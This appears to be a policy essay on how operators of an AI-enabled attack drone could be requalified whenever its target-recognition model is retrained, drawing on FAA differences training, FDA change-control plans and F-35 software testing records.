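Developers can also train the new model to imitate the old one's outputs, but it may then copy the old mistakes too. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) deals with the case closest to a weapon's, in which developers retrain on a larger dataset, gain accuracy and get many negative flips. It proposes using weights between the old and new ones. Other researchers limit the negative flip rate, even to zero, and look for the most accurate model within that limit, though in practice they replace the limit with a penalty on negative flips.

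These methods all use the cases that developers have. They make flips rarer on similar images, but none guarantees that the retrained model will keep a particular correct answer on a new image. They also slow the improvement that developers retrained the model to achieve, and a commander facing caged tanks may reasonably prefer the more accurate version.

Sheng and Lu tried using the old model for the riskiest 10% of cases. In three examples, this repaired 29% to 40% of the negative flips with the better warning sign for each. But it also lost some of the new model's correct answers, and only one of the three examples showed a clear net gain. On a weapon, the operator would also be using two versions at once without knowing which had labelled a given vehicle.

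*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) offers a more promising idea for operators. Its method keeps the model's answers and adds only the option of declining to answer, with a threshold chosen to limit how many correct answers are lost. If developers updated a weapon that way, version 5 would give either the same label as version 4 or no label. They still couldn't list every image on which it would decline, but they could tell operators in one sentence what kind of difference to expect. But such an update can't teach the model to recognise anything new, including a tank in a cage.

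### Choosing which differences to show

Even if the list is short, operators will see only a few examples from it, and the choice of examples can mislead them. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied this with 280 people and a simple computer game. A software agent crossed a board, collecting coloured balls and trying to avoid lava. Over five rounds, participants corrected the agent's moves and received an updated agent. Most then watched the old and new agents play side by side and chose which to keep.

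One group watched both agents on the board where the participants had just made their corrections. Another watched them on the board where the two agents' scores differed most. The researchers checked each choice of agent against the agents' average scores over 18 boards. When the update had made the agent worse, the second group chose correctly 72.7% of the time and the first group 42.0%. The researchers had warned everyone that updates could do harm, so a general warning was evidently not enough.

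People in the first group nevertheless rated their demonstrations higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent. They had seen the problem they complained about, and often had seen it fixed. They were also better at recognising a real improvement on that one board.

The equivalent for a weapon would be a briefing where developers show operators version 5 recognising caged tanks. The operators would probably find it clear and convincing, but they wouldn't learn how version 5 handles ambulances. A better briefing would start with the scenes where version 5 does worst compared with version 4, especially those where operators had stopped checking.

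The study used a toy game, members of the public and a handful of ready-made agents, so the effect may differ in size for soldiers. The researchers could also score both agents on every board in the set and pick the most revealing one, but weapon developers can choose only from the flips they have already found.

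## What would version-specific qualification for a retrained weapon look like?

Operators would qualify once on the weapon. For each new version of its software, a board would decide how much more training they needed, and the weapon would not start an attack for anyone who hadn't completed it. This scheme is adapted from the FAA's rules for pilots and doesn't describe how any armed force works today.

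The example throughout is a hypothetical drone. Its model draws a labelled box around each vehicle it recognises and gives the label a confidence score. The operator approves a target and the drone then flies the attack by itself, though the operator can abort until the last few seconds. Developers have retrained the model on pictures of caged tanks to produce version 5, and the board has to decide what version 4 operators need before they use it.

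### From a new model to a qualified operator

The board begins by choosing a base version to compare the retrained one against. An airline typically uses the aircraft on which its pilots first qualified, or the one it has most of. For weapon software, the best base is the version an operator last trained on, because the operator knows that version's mistakes. People in the same unit may therefore need different comparisons.

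The next step is to measure how the two versions differ. Developers list every change they made on purpose. Independent testers run both versions on the same images and sort the losses by object and condition, since an overall count can hide a pattern. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks manufacturers of medical software whether they will rerun earlier patients' data through an updated model and tell users about clinically meaningful differences. A drone unit could likewise rerun last month's footage to show its operators how version 5 behaves over the ground where they fly.

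The board then gives each difference a level from A to E. It first checks whether an operator who never read the notice could cause an unintended engagement, meaning an attack on something the operator didn't mean to attack. If so, it can't use Level A. This test follows the stricter reading of the FAA's condition that a pilot can safely forget a Level A change. For a weapon that defends a base, the test should also cover a failure to fire, since a missile that gets through can kill as many people as an attack on the wrong target.

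Then the board tries the proposed training on ordinary operators. When the FAA chooses test pilots, it considers what experience they should not have because it could bias the result. The developers' own testers would be unsuitable by that standard, because they have spent weeks watching version 5 make mistakes. The board would start with operators of version 4 who have been told nothing about version 5. If they pass, a notice or a briefing may be enough. Otherwise, a new group takes the proposed course and then the test. Failing an FAA evaluation doesn't count against a pilot's certificate, and operators need the same protection, or commanders will send only their best people.

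Testing a small group gives only weak evidence that other operators would pass. The FAA's 2026 evaluation of the 737-10 included eight pilots. If eight weapon operators all passed a test, the failure rate among all operators could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). To show at the same confidence that fewer than one operator in ten would fail, the board would need 29 passes in a row (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05). An army could probably find 29 drone operators for a test more easily than the FAA could find 29 airline pilots.

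Every operator takes the course, and for Level B or above an examiner then checks each one. The check should use images that didn't appear in the course, or it will mostly test memory. In aviation, a differences check doesn't postpone the pilot's next regular check unless it covers the same material. A weapons scheme should copy this rule, because operators who get frequent updates could otherwise go years without a full check.

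The unit records which versions each person may use. The record should identify the exact weights file, since two drones with the same version number may behave differently.

At login, the drone compares that record with the version it is running. If the two don't match, the operator can fly and watch but can't start an attack. Whoever is at the controls should always be able to abort an attack, whatever their qualifications.

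Finally, the board revises its decision in response to reports from the field. The FAA added a feedback form to its own process in 2025. If operators find that version 5 mistakes buses for missile carriers, the board adds that difference, reconsiders the level and tells everyone qualified on version 5. If the level rises, those operators would need the extra training before using version 5 again.

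Some units may retrain models themselves, and the FAA's rule for airlines that modify their own aircraft would suit them. If a modification affects what pilots need to know, the airline has to give its FAA inspector a description of the difference, an analysis of its effects and a proposed training programme. A unit that added its own pictures to the training data would have to give the board the same three things.

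### The five levels in weapon terms

Unlike the FAA's levels, these start with what the operator has to be able to do.

| Level | What the operator has to do | Minimum training | Minimum check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing new, and missing the notice makes an unintended engagement no more likely | A release note | None at the time |
| B | Remember and apply a fact, such as a new cut-off score | A briefing with examples of the new version's worst mistakes | A short test |
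| C | Recognise a new kind of mistake or a new kind of target | Practice on recorded images labelled by the new version, with the right answer after each | A scored set of fresh images |
| D | Combine several skills against the clock, such as following a target and deciding when to abort | A real-time simulator that runs the new version | Simulated missions, including attacks that the operator should abort |
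| E | Do a substantially different job, such as supervising attacks instead of approving each one | The full course, in a high-grade simulator or with the weapon on a range | The full qualification test |

The immediate answers at Level C matter because practice may be the only place where anyone corrects a habit left over from version 4.

At Level D, the FAA lets training devices simplify an aircraft only if the simplification doesn't teach pilots something false. By that standard, a drone simulator should run the same model weights as the drone.

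A Level E change would usually lead to a separate qualification, much as it can lead to a separate type rating for pilots. A separate qualification would be appropriate if a release gave the drone authority to choose its own targets, but retraining alone should rarely require one.

### A completed table for version 5

On the earlier test of 1,000 images, version 5 corrected 60 of version 4's 100 mistakes and made 30 new ones. Suppose 45 of the corrections are caged tanks that version 4 had missed, and 10 of the new mistakes are ambulances filmed at dusk that version 5 labels as military trucks. The test contains 50 ambulances, 20 of them filmed at dusk, and version 4 had labelled all 50 correctly.

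Somebody first has to decide whether version 5 is fit to use at all, since training shouldn't rescue a model that needs fixing. A reasonable official might reject it over the ambulances alone. But suppose the official accepts it because caged tanks have become the main threat and a person still approves every attack. The release also contains three changes that don't show up in the count of right and wrong labels, and the board's table might look like this:

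| Difference from version 4 | Could an operator who never read the notice cause an unintended engagement? | Training | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws boxes around caged tanks | No, the operator checks the extra boxes as usual | A | A |
| Gives higher scores, so that 0.8 now means what 0.7 used to, and draws a box from 0.6 instead of 0.5 | Yes, by trusting a weak label | B | B |
| Labels half the ambulances seen at dusk as military trucks | Yes, by approving the label without zooming in | C | C |
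| Has a new target class, rocket launchers | Yes, by approving a lorry that carries pipes | C | C |
| Keeps flying an attack after losing sight of the target, where version 4 broke off | Yes, by waiting for the drone to break off by itself | D | D |

The overall level is D/D because the change to breaking off has the highest level for both training and checking. Operators need simulator time for that change, but the board can still explain the scores in a briefing and mention the caged tanks in a release note.

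The first row stays at Level A only if testers have checked for new false alarms. If version 5 learned to associate cages with tanks, it might start marking livestock lorries as tanks, and that change would need its own row.

In the second row, developers raised the alert threshold to match the higher scores, so about as many boxes appear as before and operators can't see the change on the screen. An operator used to trusting labels above 0.8 will now trust some that version 4 would have scored at 0.7. A briefing can teach operators the new cutoff. Better still, developers could rescale the scores so that 0.8 keeps its old meaning and the table no longer needs this row.

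The rocket launchers need separate testing. The 1,000 images contain none, so the comparison between versions gives no information about them. Testers have to collect images of launchers and of things that look like them. A new class of target may also call for a new review of the weapon.

The change in the last row came from ordinary code, not retraining, and developers happened to release it with the new weights. If they held it back for version 6, version 5 would need only C/C. The delay could be a sensible way to get the better model to the front sooner or a way to avoid simulator training, so version 6 would still need its own D/D.

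The table gives developers a reason to remove differences, which is good if they restore the old break-off behaviour. But Boeing's wish to stay at Level B discouraged it from adding safety features to the MAX. A board should therefore be wary if developers drop a useful warning because operators would need training to use it.

Twenty of the new mistakes have no row because they are scattered over the test and nobody can describe what they have in common. The board can put their rate in a note. Of the 850 images without ambulances that version 4 got right, version 5 gets 20 wrong, or about one in 43. An operator who reads the note will know to keep checking, but not which kinds of images to check.

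Taking the highest row also misses combinations of differences. Suppose version 5 labels an ambulance at dusk "military truck" with a score of 0.8. An operator with habits from version 4 has two reasons to approve it, and may have only seconds to think of the new reasons not to. The board should test the whole course in missions where several differences occur together, and raise the level if operators who learned each one separately can't handle them together.

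### Small updates that add up

Developers could have reached the same ambulance problem in five steps. If each version from 4.1 to 4.5 mislabeled two more of the dusk ambulances than the version before it, version 4.5 would mislabel ten, as version 5 does.

A board that compares each release only with the one before it would see five releases in a row that each recognize two fewer ambulances out of 50, and it could easily attribute each drop to chance. If two versions are equally good at recognizing ambulances and disagree on two images, both disagreements will go against the newer version a quarter of the time (0.5²). The board might reasonably send out a release note for each of the five releases, or send none at all.

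In a direct comparison, versions 4 and 4.5 disagree on ten ambulances, and the newer version is wrong every time. If the versions were equally good, the chance of that would be 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. The pattern at dusk is also much easier to spot in ten pictures than in two. The difference between the versions belongs at Level C, although no single step appeared to need that level.

To guard against this kind of drift, the FDA's guidance recommends that manufacturers test each retrained version against both the original device and the last modified one, and that they describe the cumulative impact of all the planned changes. This matters whenever a regulator allows a small loss in performance. If each version can be two percentage points worse than the one before, the fifth can be ten points worse than the original, whereas a limit measured from the original would prevent any version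 from being more than two points worse than it.

When the board decides what training an operator needs, it should compare the new version with the one that person last trained on, which may be neither the first version nor the previous one. Someone who last trained on version 4.2 and is about to use version 4.5, for example, needs a comparison of those two, rather than a comparison with version 1 or version 4.4. Reading a release note shouldn't count as training for this purpose, because a series of notes could then keep moving the starting point forward without any further training.

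The direct comparison can also reduce training. If version 4.3 had a fault that developers repaired in version 4.4, an operator who never used version 4.3 doesn't need to learn about the fault or the repair, but training based on adding up the notes would cover both.

The military has to keep the old weights to make these comparisons. It can then run version 4 on images collected years later, when the enemy's vehicles and the test set have both changed. It needs fresh images anyway, because developers can learn too much about a test set they use repeatedly. The FDA's guidance also raises this risk.

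The board only has to compare the new release with versions that operators still rely on. If every operator has trained on version 4.2 or later, it can ignore the older ones. A regular full check on the current version would also catch some of what the comparisons miss, because examiners would see whether operators can use the software and wouldn't need to know which update had caused a problem.

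### Approving a range of changes in advance

Medical regulators have faced frequent retraining for several years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), American rules for medical devices assume that a device stays largely the same after its evaluation, and manufacturers generally have to make a new submission for significant changes. In 2022 Congress gave them an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission. The FDA's current guidance on these plans for AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

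In the plan, the manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make and describes how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and install the update. It sets the passing scores in advance. It also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. If a new version fails its tests and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it must record the failure and leave the change out.

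In one of the 2024 guidance's hypothetical examples, software monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when their condition becomes unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided its ability to detect instability stays within a set margin of the original's. The manufacturer does this and releases the new version without another submission.

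In a second scenario, the retrained model can predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer can't claim this ability without a new submission, because the plan didn't cover prediction or say how to test it. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* says that a plan isn't "blanket permission" for new uses or for unrestricted replacement of the model.

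Manufacturers have retrained real devices this way. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease. The new version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original. The developers also compared it with the previous version to confirm that it wasn't meaningfully worse for any subgroup of patients. The drone's testers would similarly check that the retrained version wasn't meaningfully worse than the previous one at recognizing ambulances at dusk.

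Suppose the Pentagon had approved a similar plan for the drone, letting developers retrain it on new pictures of existing classes as long as accuracy on each class, in each kind of light, stayed within two percentage points of version 4's. The plan would allow the better recognition of caged tanks. The rocket launchers and the new way of flying an attack would fall outside the plan and need separate approval. Version 5 would fail the test because its accuracy on ambulances at dusk fell from 100% to 50%. It would therefore never reach a unit, which would protect the operators better than any lesson could.

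The European Union's AI Act contains a comparable exemption. A substantial change to a high-risk system normally requires a new assessment, unless the provider defined the change during the first one. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the law doesn't specify how precise this definition must be. A definition as vague as "improved recognition of vehicles" would defeat the purpose, because it could cover almost any set of weights. The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it could only be a model for a weapons rule.

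### Learned software in aircraft

Aviation regulators are still working out how to approve learned software in the first place. The FAA's page on its *Technical Discipline* for machine learning states that safety assurance for such systems can't rely on traditional design assurance. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) describes uncertainty about how to certify them confidently.

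The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the FAA's warning that a learning system may adapt in ways that make it perform worse. Version-specific qualification is possible only for learned AI.

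The roadmap also considers learned software that developers update often between flights. As Unmanned Airspace reports, the FAA sees in-service data as a way to find faults quickly and judge how urgently to correct them, but the need to show that each update is safe limits how often developers can release a new version. That limit concerns the software, and if an update also changed what pilots needed to know, the manufacturer could presumably take it through the existing process for differences training, as Boeing did with the MAX's flight-control software.

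In Europe, EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025, in response to the AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), it covers AI that assists people and AI that works with them, and addresses both human factors and software assurance. It is a general framework, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply it to particular areas of aviation.

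EASA's paper on its approach lists performance monitoring and configuration control among the elements of AI assurance. Configuration control means knowing which version is installed where, and a drone that checks operators at login depends on it. EASA also asks for evidence that a system works within a declared operational domain, such as certain kinds of weather or terrain. Operators can use this information to keep a weapon out of conditions in which nobody has tested it.

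### What advance approval leaves undone for the operator

Suppose the drone's developers fix the problem with ambulances and remove the launchers and the new attack behaviour. The resulting version 5.1 recognises caged tanks and loses no accuracy on anything else, but it still gives higher scores. It passes every test in the approved plan, so the developers may release it. Operators who trust any label above 0.8 will now approve weaker ones, and they would not have learned this from the plan. A clinic that kept its old cut-off for new chest X-ray software would have the same problem.

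The FDA's guidance recommends that the labelling warn users that updates may change a device's performance, inputs or use. One of its questions for manufacturers is whether users will be able to read about an update before installing it, or decline it. The plan should also describe how the manufacturer will communicate with users and, "as appropriate", train them, but the guidance has no levels for deciding when training is appropriate or how much is enough.

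Public summaries suggest that manufacturers of AI medical devices mostly tell users about updates through the labelling or instructions. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) covers 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, 43 of which had a predetermined change control plan. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 74% of the plans described how users would be notified. Of those, 70% relied on changes to the labelling or instructions, and only 33% on a message in the software itself. Some plans may contain more than their public summaries do. A doctor who has used a device for a year has little reason to reread the instructions, and a drone operator has even less time to do so.

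Adding the operator to the plan would be a fairly small step. The board could set a training level in advance for each change in the approved range. A gain in an existing class would be Level A, a shift in scores beyond a set amount would be Level B, and a new kind of mistake that people could learn to recognise would be Level C. Developers would then have to produce the lesson and release it together with the weights.

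Even so, a limit on error rates doesn't determine which errors the model makes. Versions 6 and 7 might both mislabel 2% of ambulances, but version 6 mostly at dusk and version 7 mostly in snow. A regulator looking only at the error rate would judge them equally good, but an operator who learned on version 6 to be careful at dusk might not know to be careful in snow with version 7.

One way around this is to train operators for the whole approved range instead of for each version. If the plan guarantees that no version will mislabel more than 2% of ambulances, operators can learn that anything labeled a truck might be an ambulance, and check every one in every kind of light. They wouldn't need retraining as long as the model stayed within the range. The drawback is that they could never learn to rely on what a particular version does well, so they would be slower than operators who knew it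 closely. That seems a good trade when a drone can circle for another minute while the operator zooms in, but it is a bad one for a crew with ten seconds to stop a missile.

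## Could such a scheme keep pace with updates, and who would enforce it?

A large force couldn't put every operator through a simulator session every two weeks, but it could probably keep up if most updates needed only a notice. Finding someone to enforce the scheme looks harder. The Pentagon's operational testing office is independent enough to set training levels but has little power to stop a release, and the planned Autonomous Warfare Command would help buy the software it had to judge.

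### How often the military updates its software

The F-35 fighter programme planned to deliver small groups of new capabilities every six months, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter*. The Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E (2024), found that this schedule "was not achievable or sustainable" and that trying to meet it had delayed new capabilities. The programme switched to a 12-month cycle in December 2021 and missed that too. Version 30R07 reached the field in May 2022, but its successor, 30R08, had not done so by the end of September 2025, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, the office's report for fiscal year 2025. Developers had planned three test versions of 30R08 and needed at least 13.

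To get commercial AI models much faster, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) issued an AI strategy in January 2026 that requires vendors to be able to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) quotes the memo as making this "a primary procurement criterion". The rule probably matters more for general-purpose models than for a drone's target-recognition software. But in the same memo the Department of War (2026) told the military services to keep up-to-date catalogues of their data, which should make any model easier to retrain.

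The Department of War's newest general policy on software, the instruction *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), took effect on 8 September. Outside research and prototyping, it covers nearly all Pentagon software, including embedded systems. Developers are to treat software as "never done", release it frequently and test it continuously instead of at a final gate. The instruction sets no interval between updates.

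Parts of the instruction would help a version-specific scheme. The services must set performance benchmarks for each AI-enabled capability, verify them before deployment and monitor them afterwards. They must also involve representative users regularly, for example in usability tests, and the results could give a training board some of its evidence. Developers must record the models, versions and significant datasets "used to generate or test software", but this seems to mean AI that writes code, so it may not cover a model that recognises tanks.

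Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that a person must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. It is unclear whether new weights would count as such a change. The AI training in the Pentagon's instruction is for development teams, and no clause requires anyone to requalify the software's users.

None of these documents specifies how often a weapon's model would be retrained. Every two weeks would be fast, but a unit that retrained on its own drone footage might manage it.

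### What 26 updates a year would cost

If a force of 2,000 operators received an update every two weeks, and each update required four hours on a training device, each operator would spend 26 × 4 = 104 hours a year on requalification, or more than two and a half working weeks. The whole force would spend 208,000 hours, equal to the annual work of 104 people at 2,000 hours each.

Each release would also take 8,000 device hours. A device that runs 12 hours every day provides 168 hours in two weeks, so the force would need 48 devices. Even then, the last operators would finish just as the next version arrived, and on an average day half the force wouldn't be qualified on the newest version. Training everybody within two days would take 334 devices.

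A 15-minute notice for each update costs 6.5 hours per operator, but it is enough only for Level A changes. A force could instead sort the updates by what they change:

| Training policy | Hours per operator per year | Hours for the force |
|---|---|---|
| Four hours on a device for every update | 104 | 208,000 |
| 20 notices, four one-hour briefings and two device sessions | 17 | 34,000 |
| One combined update every three months, with four hours on a device | 16 | 32,000 |
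| A 15-minute notice for every update | 6.5 | 13,000 |

Seventeen hours a year seems manageable. But the mix in that row is a guess, and experience with the F-35 suggests that a force shouldn't expect nearly every update to be harmless. In fiscal 2025, testers wrote 17 deficiency reports on 30R08, six of them in the most severe category. Many concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions. DOT&E took this as a sign that testing for such losses was inadequate. People wrote most of that code by hand, so engineers could at least look for the change that had caused each fault.

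Sorting the updates also takes time. Suppose the board needs six weeks to compare two versions, write a lesson and try it on ordinary operators. With a release every two weeks, it would be working on three versions at once, and each would reach units six weeks after developers had finished it. Developers of the F-35's ground logistics software planned a similar overlap, with a release every six months and 18 months of work on each, according to DOT&E's fiscal 2024 report, *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*.

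### Simulators that run old software

These calculations assume that the training devices run the new version, but the F-35 record suggests that they might not. The US military tests and trains in a high-end simulator called the Joint Simulation Environment. The Air Force planned to open a site in Nevada by the end of 2025 with up to 12 F-35 cockpits in the configuration that testers had used in 2023. That configuration, 30S02, is several releases older than 30R07, the software aircraft had been flying with since May 2022.

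A newer cockpit model, matching 30R08, was in preparation. In its fiscal 2024 report, DOT&E expected the programme to have the model accredited for operational tests in fiscal 2026, but a year later it expected accreditation in fiscal 2027. Pilots may be able to train on the new model before then, and ordinary squadron simulators may match the aircraft more closely. The programme planned to fund only two more versions of the cockpit model under its initial contract for the current upgrade, but DOT&E recommended funding one for every release that adds capabilities.

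A weapons scheme could adopt that recommendation as a rule, so that no version reaches a unit until the training device runs it. This should be easier for a retrained model than for a fighter, because developers can copy the same weights file to the drone and the simulator. The simulator's images are a bigger problem, because a model may handle computer-generated ambulances well and still mislabel real ones at dusk. Operators would therefore need recorded footage from real flights to see the new mistakes.

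### Two versions in one unit

Forces rarely update everything at once. By the end of September 2025, 158 of the 812 F-35s delivered to the US services had new computers and displays, known as Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3), which need a different line of software from the one the rest used.

A unit might have 12 attack drones, six running version 4 and six running version 5. Six of its 12 operators have qualified on version 5, and the other six only on version 4. At first everyone has a drone to use. But each attack destroys a drone, and once the unit has used up its version 4 drones, half of its operators can't attack, even though six drones are left. Their commander would be under strong pressure to let them use version 5 anyway.

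The unit could avoid this by updating all its drones and training all its operators together, away from the front. That becomes difficult if updates come every two weeks. New drones may also arrive with a version that nobody in the unit has used. Operators qualified on both versions have to remember which one they are using, so the screen should show it prominently throughout a mission.

### Keeping the list of mistakes secret

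Operators need a table of the situations in which version 5 fails, but an enemy could use it too. If the table recorded that version 5 often misses tanks parked beside buildings, the enemy would park its tanks there. Yet the force would have to give the table to 2,000 people, some of whom work near the front and could be captured.

The Pentagon already withholds much of this kind of information. DOT&E left the F-35's combat effectiveness results out of its public fiscal 2024 report because they were in a classified report. The public copy of DOT&E's February 2024 assessment is partly redacted. The Aviationist's *DOT&E Says No Combat-Capable TR-3-Configured F-35s Were Delivered in FY2025* (2026) notes that the full capabilities of the TR-3 upgrade are undisclosed.

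Some secrecy is compatible with good training. Operators can follow an instruction to "zoom in on every truck at dusk" without knowing how often the model is wrong or why. But those who know the reason for an instruction may apply it better in unforeseen situations. Secrecy also excludes people who might notice an omission. The FAA circulates its proposals to airlines and pilots' associations, but a military board could show its table only to people with clearances, most of whom would work for the armed forces or their suppliers.

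### Updates that can't wait

Delaying an update can kill people too. At Dhahran in 1991, the corrected Patriot software arrived the day after the Scud attack. Operators didn't need to do anything differently with it, so a sensible scheme would have required only a notice, not four hours of crew training before installation.

The difficult case is an urgent update that also introduces new mistakes, such as one that lets a model recognise caged tanks but makes it mislabel ambulances. Soldiers could die while the unit waits two weeks for training, but operators who use the model without training could kill patients in an ambulance. No general rule can settle whether to wait, because the answer depends on how many tanks and ambulances are around and whether the unit has another way to stop the tanks.

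The scheme would therefore need an exception. A senior commander might be able to authorise unqualified operators to use a version for 14 days, after reading what the board knows about that version's mistakes and recording the reason in writing. Someone outside the command should count these authorisations. If 20 of the year's 26 versions reached operators this way, the requalification rule would have little practical effect.

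### Who would want more training?

The FAA doesn't build, buy or operate the airliners it approves, and a separate agency, the NTSB, investigates crashes and publishes its findings. Armed forces largely certify themselves. The service that wants a weapon quickly also pays for the training, supplies the operators and decides whether they are ready.

A separate regulator is no guarantee, as the FAA's approval of the MAX showed. The commercial incentive that led Boeing to mislead the FAA would be at least as strong here. In the hypothetical force, a supplier would save its customer 195,000 hours a year if it could get a notice accepted in place of a device session. It might well put "no new training" in its bid, much as Boeing promised Southwest a payment on each aircraft if pilots couldn't fly both 737s interchangeably. The service would also want those hours back, so it would have every reason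 to believe the promise, and neither side would benefit immediately from a higher training level.

Current policy adds to the pressure. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has called barriers in testing and other areas "operational risks". According to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), the January strategy lists testing and certification among possible "blockers". A board meets monthly to remove such obstacles and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

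Hegseth has a point that slow testing is a danger in war. But a requalification rule that appeared only in Pentagon policy would be fragile, because the board could waive it for the update that needed it most. Congress would have to put the basic duty into law, though it could leave training levels and lessons to the military.

The scheme would also depend on honest reports from the field, but problems can easily go unreported. For example, F-35 pilots sometimes have to reset the aircraft's mission systems in flight, but they have historically underreported these resets, and the maintenance system can't log them automatically. A drone could record each time an operator rejected a label or aborted an attack, so that investigators outside the unit wouldn't have to rely on people's memories alone.

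### Could the testing office do it?

DOT&E is the closest thing the Pentagon has to an independent certifier. It oversees operational testing of major programmes and reports on them separately from the people who run them. Its F-35 reports are blunt, and much of what the public knows about the aircraft's software problems comes from them.

But the office mostly reports and recommends. In its fiscal 2024 report, it said it had directed the F-35's test team to keep measuring the radar signature of two aircraft of each variant, but nobody had done so. A year later, nobody had made such measurements on any variant since the initial operational test. The services also began accepting TR-3 jets in July 2024, when the office expected proper operational testing of them to be about two years away.

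Capacity is another problem. Testers carried out only three of the nine cybersecurity tests planned for the F-35 in fiscal 2025, mainly because the team had lost so many people. To judge 26 versions a year of even one weapon, a board would need a permanent staff and a steady supply of operators to test.

The September instruction helps with speed because it requires testers to accept validated automated results and data from systems in use as evidence. Automated tests can count negative flips overnight, but the board would still need to test people at a screen to learn whether a tired operator will notice that a label has become less reliable.

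The office could probably do the job if Congress gave it the staff and made its training levels binding. It would then make personnel decisions, which the services have traditionally guarded. They might accept this more readily if the office set only the minimum and left them to run the courses.

### Could the Autonomous Warfare Command do it?

Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, and the Pentagon wants it to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it will have "service-like authorities" and that each military department is phasing in job specialties for autonomous systems. At present, a soldier and a marine could receive different training on the same drone. A single command with its own specialists could train operators in every service the same way and keep one record of who has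 qualified on which version.

But the command would be a poor judge of how much training an update needs. Hegseth wants it to "fuse procurement with operations" and help troops and engineers adapt quickly. Its approved mission, which Vincent quotes from the memo of 30 November, includes working with industry to "rapidly build and sustain" affordable unmanned systems. A commander with that mission would look slow each time the command held back an update for training. Williams (2026) reports in *Under new management* that Hegseth created the post of portfolio manager for unmanned systems by memo in July 2026. That manager would presumably have the same conflict.

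It would be better for the command to train operators and keep the records, and for the testing office to set the level. Congress could write this into law, because the command needs legislation and its planners intend to discuss its proposed powers with Congress by 31 December 2026. But according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing authority if Congress doesn't act, so the command may start work without this requirement.

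### Ways to need less training

A force has several ways to reduce the burden, and none is free.

If developers combined their work into one release every three months, operators would need four sessions a year instead of 26. An improvement would wait about six weeks on average to reach operators, which is a long time when the enemy is changing its equipment. A bundle with more differences may also need more than four hours of training, and four eight-hour sessions would take 32 hours a year. Releasing less often also doesn't guarantee better releases, as the F-35's move to a 12-month cycle didn't fix its schedule problems. Developers could still retrain the software every two weeks for testing, but send units only the quarterly version and urgent corrections.

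Rejecting models with too many negative flips spares operators from learning mistakes that developers could remove, and takes none of their time. But a poorly chosen limit can block good updates. Suppose testers check 100 combinations of vehicle and conditions separately, and each check wrongly fails a harmless update 5% of the time. If the checks are independent, a harmless update has a more than 99% chance of failing at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). Testers can make each check harder to fail, but they then need many more images to catch real losses. A strict limit would also block some updates that a well-informed commander would choose, such as one that loses a little accuracy on lorries but gains a lot on missile launchers.

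**Narrowing the permitted use.** Operators who haven't requalified might use version 5 only in daylight, or only with a second person's approval. The software could enforce some of these limits by switching off a new target class until the operator has trained on it. To let pilots start training, the services similarly accepted the TR-3 jets with some combat functions disabled. Those pilots were waiting for working software rather than a course, but the drawback is similar. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report* reports that the newer jets still couldn't fly in combat, and that Air Force officials partly blamed them for a fall in readiness in 2025. A temporary limit can last for years, and it protects only against the mistakes that testers have found.

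**Showing changes on the screen.** A drone could run versions 4 and 5 together and flag every vehicle they label differently. This would flag every negative flip, whether or not testers had found it. On the earlier test of 1,000 images, operators would see between 90 and 130 flags, including all 30 new mistakes. That is much better than any warning based on the new model's confidence alone. But the drone would need enough computing power to run two models, and operators might start ignoring a flag that appeared on about one image in ten. Mistakes that both versions made in the same way would get no flag.

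Experience with cars suggests that alerts and notes cannot replace training. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes Tesla's recall of two million cars in December 2023 over drivers' misuse of its Autosteer function. Tesla sent a software update with more prominent alerts and a written summary. Drivers didn't have to read the summary or pass a test, and videos suggest that the instructions were easy to ignore. The US road safety regulator opened a new investigation four months later.

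Operators trained to doubt every version of the software don't need a new course for each one. The Navy has long taught Aegis crews similar caution. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 manual which warns that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft may be faulty, and advises crews to send aircraft to look at an unidentified contact. But if time is short and the right response doesn't come, the manual says, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". Such caution works only when there is time for a second look, and the crew of the Vincennes misread correct information under stress. Caution also slows operators down on targets that the model recognises reliably.

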